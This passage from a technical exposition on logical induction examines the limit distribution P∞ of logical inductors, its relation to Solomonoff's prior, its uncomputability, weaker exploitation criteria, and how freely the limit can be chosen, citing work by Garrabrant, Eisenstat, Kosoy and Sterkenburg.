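M does not dominate P∞. Garrabrant and colleagues give the completions of PA as the example in their 2017 summary. A completion can be coded as a sequence of bits by numbering the sentences of arithmetic and letting the nth bit stand for the truth value of the nth sentence. A computer can list the constraints that PA and logic place on the bits, so P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that code completions of PA. M gives that set probability 0.

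To see why, suppose M gave the completions a total weight r > 0. For some length k, the strings of length k that begin a completion carry a total weight of at most 6r/5. There are finitely many of these strings, so a program can contain them all. To judge sentence n, the program runs M's computation until it has found at least 4r/5 of weight on longer strings that extend them, then answers with the value of bit n that has the majority of that weight. If it answered "false" for a theorem, at least 2r/5 of the weight would lie on strings that contradict PA. That would leave at most 4r/5 for the completions, but their total weight is r. So the program would answer "true" for every theorem and "false" for every refutable sentence, and no program can do that for PA.

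Conditioning Solomonoff's prior on the axioms of arithmetic therefore means conditioning on an event whose probability shrinks to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the conditional probabilities may behave badly as it shrinks. P∞ does not have this problem, which is a clear advantage over the standard prior for empirical data and directly relevant to mathematics.

### What the guarantees cost

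This advantage means that P∞ is not computable. M dominates every computable distribution and gives the completions of PA weight 0, so every computable distribution also gives them weight 0, whereas P∞ gives them positive weight. A program can compute a logical inductor's prices, which converge to P∞, but no program can determine in general when a price has come within 0.01 of its limit. The same argument shows that any prior that gives PA positive probability is uncomputable, including Demski's. The fair-coin measure can be computable only because it gives PA probability 0.

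Like Demski's prior, P∞ never becomes certain of a general law from its instances alone, and here uniform non-dogmatism is the reason. Let B be a new predicate, and list the sentences

"some x is not B", B(0), B(1), B(2), …

Any finite number of these are consistent together, so all of them are, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many. P∞ therefore gives some positive probability E to the worlds in which every numbered thing is B and the law "for all x, B(x)" is still false. If the law itself has probability L, then

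P∞(law | first n instances) → L / (L + E).

With L = 0.02 and E = 0.01, belief in the law rises toward 2/3 but never exceeds it, so P∞ fails Gaifman inductivity.

The same gap appears in arithmetic. For each n, PA proves that it has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, so P∞ gives every such sentence probability 1. Yet it gives Con(PA), which generalizes over all n, a probability below 1. The finite-stage prices seem to reflect more confidence in PA's consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" tends to 1.

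A better-designed inductor could not close the gap, since the Sawin–Demski theorem applies to the limit of every logical inductor.

### Trading against the limit itself

Even if someone obtained P∞ and used its probabilities as market prices from the first day, the result would not be a logical inductor, because logical inductors are computable by definition and P∞ is not. The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves the stronger claim that a polynomial-time trader exploits any prices that stay the same every day.

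The trader uses a binary tree of sentences. Level m contains the 2^m sentences of the form "the first m bits are σ", exactly one of which is true. Their prices must add up to 1, since otherwise a trader could make a riskless profit, so at least one costs at most 2^(−m). On day n, the trader sells whatever it holds and buys one dollar's worth of the nth sentence in the tree.

Because prices never change, each sale returns exactly the dollar spent, and the trader is never down by more than one dollar. When it reaches the cheapest sentence on level 20, its dollar buys at least 1,048,576 shares, each worth a dollar if the sentence is true. Deeper levels offer larger possible gains. These gains can all occur in a single world. If the trader starts at the top of the tree and takes the cheaper branch at every fork, the price at least halves each time, and its gains have no upper limit in the world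 where every sentence on that path is true.

A true logical inductor escapes this trader because its prices move. The trader can no longer count on getting its dollar back.

For theories such as PA, the post builds the tree from unprovable sentences. Sam Eisenstat noted in a comment that not all of its branches correspond to possible worlds, because Con(PA + Con(PA)) implies Con(PA). He suggested building the tree from self-referential sentences like Gödel's, which the theory cannot decide. The argument works with that change.

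The trader cannot guarantee a profit, which may weaken the case against P∞ as a prior. Under P∞, a sentence priced at one in a million has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a million to one, so each purchase has an expected gain of zero. A mathematician who believed P∞ would see no reason to refuse the bet. The post credits "Sam" with separating two demands within the criterion, that prices allow no arbitrage and that they not severely underprice any sentence. P∞ satisfies the first completely, but the trader relies on the second. The post concludes that the criterion is too strong.

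### Weaker definitions of exploitation

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways to weaken the logical induction criterion. One is to count a trader as exploiting the market only if the worlds where it gains without bound have positive probability under "some appropriate measure". The world at the end of the cheapest path has probability 0. No program can print its bits, because if one could, uniform non-dogmatism would keep the prices of its initial segments above some positive ε.

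But the trader visits every branch, so it gains without bound in every world whose initial segments have prices that shrink to 0. Each of these worlds has probability 0 under P∞, but together they have positive probability. This is because P∞ dominates the fair-coin measure, meaning that it gives every set of worlds at least a fixed fraction of that set's fair-coin probability, and the fair-coin measure gives these worlds a total probability of 1. The trader therefore exploits P∞ whether the "appropriate measure" is P∞ or the fair-coin measure.

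The other suggestion is to require that the trader's value tend to infinity. The tree trader would then no longer qualify, because in the world at the end of the cheapest path it is down a dollar on most days and has an enormous paper gain on only a few. Eisenstat replied with a trader that would qualify. It buys φ₁, then φ₁ ∧ φ₂, then φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃, and so on, choosing the sentences so that the nth conjunction has probability at most 2^(−n). It spends 2^(−n) dollars on the nth conjunction, so it gets at least one share each time and spends at most a dollar in total. If all the φs are true, the trader's value after n purchases is at least n − 1 dollars and never falls back. Whenever a conjunction turns out to be too expensive, the trader sells it at the price it paid and tries another sentence. Eisenstat left out the continuity details as routine.

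P∞ passes the test if both requirements are imposed at once. Trades at P∞'s prices have zero expected value under P∞. If a trader's value tended to infinity on worlds with total probability δ, then on some late day it would exceed 2/δ on worlds with at least half that probability, contributing more than a dollar to the average. Losses elsewhere are at most a dollar, so the average would be positive, but it must be zero. This argument uses only the coherence of P∞. The fair-coin measure also passes the combined test, so the test can't be used to distinguish a prior that learns from one that doesn't.

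A participant in a later forum discussion described unpublished work on another weaker criterion, crediting Eisenstat with most of the proof. Roughly, a trader exploits the prices under this criterion only if it actually makes the money, so some constant distributions, including P∞, count as inductors. The participant recalled a theorem that any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, perhaps under further technical assumptions. The participant was later asked for a write-up but had not yet produced one. Eisenstat's objection implies that the definition must require more than a value tending to infinity in some possible world. If the theorem holds, the two criteria are equivalent for methods that must learn from whatever theorems arrive, and the original excludes only those additional prices that are fitted in advance to a particular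 theory, such as the constant prices P∞.

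## How far the limit can be chosen

Each logical inductor has its own limit, so anyone who wants to use P∞ as a prior has to choose which limit to use. Non-dogmatism, the Occam bound and the domination of Solomonoff's M hold for all of these limits, but only up to constants that nobody has specified. The limits can therefore differ a great deal on a particular sentence.

### The choices inside the algorithm

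Garrabrant and colleagues construct their inductor by setting prices against a single combined trader. They list all the polynomial-time traders and give each one a series of accounts with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. An account stops trading once it has lost its whole budget in some world that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out. The combined trader sums the orders from all the accounts, weighting those from trader k's account with budget b by 2^(−k−b). To find the prices for day n, the algorithm goes through a list of all finite tables of rational prices and stops at the first one where the combined orders would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars under every truth assignment. The combined trader therefore never gains more than a dollar in total. Since it would gain without bound if any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, none of them can.

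The order of the traders is arbitrary, and so are the weights. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, proves that any positive weights will do, provided that weight times budget, summed over all the accounts, is finite. (Kosoy leaves computation aside. For computable prices, the weights must be computable too.)

A small example shows how the weights affect prices. Suppose only two traders are active. At price p, an optimist orders 0.8 − p shares of φ and a pessimist orders 0.2 − p, where a negative order is a sale. If the optimist comes first in the list and has weight 1/2, while the pessimist has weight 1/4, the market clears when

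1/2 · (0.8 − p) + 1/4 · (0.2 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.6. If the two traders swap places, p = 0.4. This is only one day's price, and its effect on the limit is hard to trace. The optimist keeps buying from the pessimist, so one of them is losing money in every world, and sooner or later their budgets run out and other traders determine the price.

The order in which the algorithm lists price tables also affects which prices it chooses. If the only active trader buys φ below 0.3, sells it above 0.7 and does nothing in between, every price from 0.3 to 0.7 clears the market, and the algorithm picks the first one on its list.

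*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that requiring the prices to resist more powerful traders doesn't narrow the choice of limit. Keeping only the prices of days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on from any logical inductor, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n), gives a sequence with the same limit. A polynomial-time trader has enough time on those days to carry out any strategy that takes time exponential in n, so the new sequence resists exponential-time traders. Conversely, any inductor that resists exponential-time traders also resists polynomial-time ones. Over the empty theory, the two requirements therefore allow exactly the same limits.

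### The theory and the order of its theorems

The deductive process supplies a theory and an order in which its theorems appear. The theory affects the limit, which must assign probability 1 to every theorem. If one obtains the inductor by conditioning a universal inductor, the order need not affect the limit.

To see this, let U be a universal inductor and let ψₙ be the conjunction of the first n theorems of Γ in some listing that a program can write out quickly. As n grows, U∞(ψₙ) falls to a limit c, and uniform non-dogmatism makes c positive. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem they call persistence of knowledge. It implies that if U∞(ψₙ) tends to c, then so does the day-n price Uₙ(ψₙ). The same holds for φ ∧ ψₙ, so the conditional price

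Uₙ(φ ∧ ψₙ) / Uₙ(ψₙ)

tends to the probability that U∞ gives φ conditional on the whole of Γ. That number does not depend on the order of the theorems. Hahn's workshop asked for this kind of stability, and Eisenstat's prior has it too.

In the original algorithm, the order in which theorems appear affects prices through the traders' budgets. If a theorem appears late, worlds that contradict it remain possible for longer, and the algorithm may close a trader's account because of a loss in one of them. This can change the daily prices, but it doesn't necessarily change the limit.

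### Solomonoff's choice of machine

Solomonoff's theory has a similar problem. His prior M depends on the choice of universal computer, and there are infinitely many. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that choosing a computer is equivalent to choosing computable weights for a mixture of hypotheses, much as Garrabrant and colleagues weight their traders.

Any two versions of M dominate each other, so the usual reply is that the choice between them matters only up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg points out that this guarantees little about a particular sequence. If the sequence is fixed before the computers are chosen, the ratio between its two probabilities can be anything at all. Once the computers are fixed, the t-th roots of the two probabilities converge to each other as the sequence's length t grows, but this is a weak form of agreement. Any two versions still have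 some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Sterkenburg calls this the problem of variance and reports that many see it as a main challenge for the theory. Sterkenburg also writes that arguments for some computer being the most natural "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

### Setting finitely many probabilities by hand

A theorem about logical inductors shows that, for any positive rational target probabilities on a finite set of events, some universal inductor has a limit that gives every event exactly its target. The theorem requires that the targets add up to 1, that exactly one of the events must happen, and that each event is settled by finitely many bits.

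The proof adds one more trader to the combined trader. If event k has target aₖ and price pₖ, the new trader orders aₖ − pₖ shares of it, so it buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. Averaged over the events, with the targets as weights, its gain for the day is

(a₁ − p₁)² + (a₂ − p₂)² + … ,

which is never negative. The prices still keep the combined trader from gaining more than a dollar. With the original weights, all the other accounts together can lose at most two dollars, so the new trader can't gain more than three dollars in any world. Its average gain can't exceed three dollars either, which means that the squared gaps, summed over all days, come to at most 3. The price of any one event can therefore miss its target by 0.1 or more on at most 300 days, and all the prices converge to their targets.

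The other traders must not be able to make unlimited profit from the new trader. Since the new trader's average gain is never negative and its gains are at most three dollars, its loss in the worlds where event k happens is at most 3(1 − aₖ)/aₖ dollars. This bound is $3 for a target of 1/2 and $3,069 for a target of 1/1,024. The loss is always finite, so the other traders' gains stay bounded too and the prices form a logical inductor.

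Therefore, for any distribution on bit strings, any finite list of such events and any margin of error, some limit agrees with the distribution to within that margin on every event in the list. In other words, the limits are dense under weak convergence.

The construction also works over PA. With Con(PA) and its negation as the two events, it can give Con(PA) any rational limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, such as 1 percent or 99 percent. This appears to have been the first logical inductor with a known limiting probability for a particular independent sentence.

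It also shows that the order in which theorems are listed can affect the limit. Suppose an algorithm sets the target for Con(PA) at 0.3 if the first theorem in a listing of PA has an even number of symbols, and at 0.7 if it has an odd number. This algorithm produces a logical inductor for every listing, but two listings of the same theory can lead to different limits.

For any finite set of atoms, we can choose a limit that agrees with the fair-coin measure on that set. For ten atoms, we give each of the 1,024 patterns of truth values a target probability of 1/1,024. In Christiano's example, we learn that exactly nine of ten unrelated atoms are true, and this limit then gives each atom a probability of 0.9.

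But another limit gives the lopsided answer. It keeps the total probability of the ten patterns with exactly one false atom at 10/1,024, but gives half of it to the pattern in which only the first atom is false, a quarter to the one in which only the second is false, and so on, with the last two patterns getting 1/512 of it each. After learning that exactly nine of the ten atoms are true, this limit gives the first atom a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.75, as in Christiano's complaint. The logical induction criterion permits both answers. If 0.9 is correct, the reason has to come from something other than the criterion, such as a requirement to treat atoms symmetrically.

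*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests that the criterion restricts how prices approach the limit rather than the limit itself. This is nearly right for finite sets of atoms, where the only restriction on the limit is that no pattern may have probability 0. But the criterion does restrict the probabilities that the limit assigns to infinite families of sentences, as domination and uniform non-dogmatism show.

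### Matching every event at once

Weak convergence compares probabilities for finitely many events at a time. Total variation distance is stricter, because it is the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, including events that depend on infinitely many bits. By this measure, some distributions are as far as possible from the limit of every logical inductor.

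Let W be an infinite bit string that is not limit-computable, meaning that no computable sequence of guesses converges to it. Every universal inductor's limit gives W probability 0, so its distance from the distribution that gives W probability 1 is 1, the maximum.

To see why, suppose some limit gave W a probability w > 0. The probabilities of longer and longer initial segments of W fall toward w, so some segment σ has probability below 2w. More than half of σ's probability then belongs to W, so each later bit of W is the value that has more than half of σ's probability. Since the limit is limit-computable, a program could keep improving its estimates of these probabilities and would eventually settle on the right value for each bit. So W would be limit-computable after all.

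The truths of arithmetic can be written as an infinite string whose nth bit records whether the nth sentence is true of the natural numbers. By Tarski's theorem, this string is not limit-computable, so every P∞ gives probability 0 to the world in which exactly the truths of arithmetic hold, even though it gives positive probability to PA and to any finite collection of those truths.

This result leaves open how close a limit can come to the fair-coin measure, which is computable. In fact, a limit can come as close as one likes without ever being equal to it. Take a universal inductor P that resists exponential-time traders, which one can get by thinning out an ordinary one. Choose a small ε and form the prices

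Qₙ = (1 − ε) · (fair-coin measure) + ε · Pₙ.

Suppose some polynomial-time trader exploited Q without ever being down by more than b dollars. On a given day, let F be the expected payout, under fair coins, of all the shares it has bought so far, which is also what they would have cost at fair-coin prices. Let C be what they would have cost at P's prices. At Q's prices they cost (1 − ε)F + εC, so the trader's expected profit under fair coins is ε(F − C). That can't be below −b, so C is at most F + b/ε. The same shares would therefore have cost less than b/ε more at P's prices than at Q's, so a trader who placed the same orders against P would exploit P, which is impossible.

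The copying trader has to compute the fair-coin probabilities of the sentences it trades. Doing this with truth tables can take exponential time, which is why P must not be exploitable by exponential-time traders. So Q is a universal inductor, and its limit is within ε of the fair-coin measure on every event.

The same argument works for any distribution whose probabilities a program can calculate exactly, if one thins out P far enough. For example, a limit can assign 99.9 percent probability to the bits being the binary digits of π.

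With ε = 2^(−1,000), the limit of Q would learn very slowly. In a run of zeros, the probability it assigns to another zero would stay close to chance for roughly the first thousand bits, and only then rise. It would still satisfy every theorem about limits, because the unspecified constants in those theorems can be that small.

For arithmetic, however, mixing in fair coins makes no difference. The fair-coin measure gives the completions of PA probability 0, so conditioning on PA removes the fair-coin part and leaves P∞ conditioned on PA. But in an inductor over PA, the added trader can move the probability of Con(PA) to any rational number strictly between 0 and 1.

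### Do the limits dominate each other?

Garrabrant's question from 2016, whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other, appears to be still open.

The proof that every P∞ dominates Solomonoff's M doesn't carry over to another inductor's limit. In that proof, the traders' estimates of M only rise, so a string that looks underpriced stays underpriced. Estimates of another inductor's limit can also fall, so a trader may buy a string because the other inductor's price for it is high, and that price may then drop sharply.

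Some pairs of limits dominate each other. If Q is the mixture of fair coins and P described above, Q∞ dominates P∞ because it is at least ε times P∞, and P∞ dominates Q∞ because it dominates the fair-coin measure.

If the answer is yes for all pairs, logical inductors will be in the same position as Solomonoff's predictors, and the total logarithmic penalties of two limits will differ by at most a constant on any data. But that constant could be arbitrarily large. One limit can give the first atom a probability of 1/2 while another gives it one in a million, and then the fixed fraction in the definition of domination can be at most two in a million. So a positive answer would help little in choosing a prior for a particular open problem. If the answer is no, even this weak agreement fails for some pair of limits.

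### Averages of inductors and averages of limits

The average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is not always a logical inductor, which matters to a mathematician who would average two priors rather than choose between them. In geometrical terms, the set of logical inductors is not convex. Garrabrant gave a counterexample in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, answering a question from Eisenstat.

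The counterexample uses sentences similar to the liar sentence. Let P be a logical inductor over PA, and let φₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when Pₙ(φₙ) is below 1/2. Traders buy φₙ when its price is below 1/2 and sell it when the price is above 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1/2 so closely that no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing which side of 1/2 it will fall on.

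We can also build an inductor P′ that resists traders with much more time, enough to calculate Pₙ(φₙ) on day n. These traders can determine whether φₙ is true, so P′ must price it close to 1 if it is true and close to 0 if it is false. The average of the prices from P and P′ then tends to be near 3/4 for true sentences and near 1/4 for false ones.

An ordinary trader that sees only the average can now infer the answer from the price. It buys a share of φₙ when the price is near 3/4, or sells one when the price is near 1/4, then waits until PA proves or disproves the sentence before trading again. Each round earns about 25 cents, and the trader never has more than one bet open, so it exploits the average.

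The counterexample does not count against averaging the limits. PA proves or disproves every φₙ, so P∞ and P′∞ both give each φₙ probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and so does their average. A trader can exploit the averaged prices as they converge to the average of the limits, but some other sequence of prices might converge to the same distribution without being exploitable.

The set of limits is not convex either, for a much simpler reason that a comment on the post attributes to a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis. There are only countably many computer programs, so there are only countably many logical inductors and limits. Any two different limits have uncountably many mixtures, one for each real number between 0 and 1, so most of these mixtures can't be limits.

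Almost all of the mixtures ruled out this way have weights that no program can compute, so nobody would use them in practice. The comment leaves open whether mixtures with rational or computable weights, such as a 50–50 average, are always limits, and no later result seems to have settled it. By the density theorem, for any finite list of events, some limit comes as close as one likes to the average on that list.

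The argument for mixing in fair coins doesn't extend to a second inductor, because it relies on the fair-coin prices staying the same every day. When both sets of prices move, a trader may profit from the movements. Another commenter suggested looking at pairs of inductors in which each one's traders can see the other's prices. That would rule out Garrabrant's counterexample, since P's traders could then read the truth of φₙ from the prices of P′.
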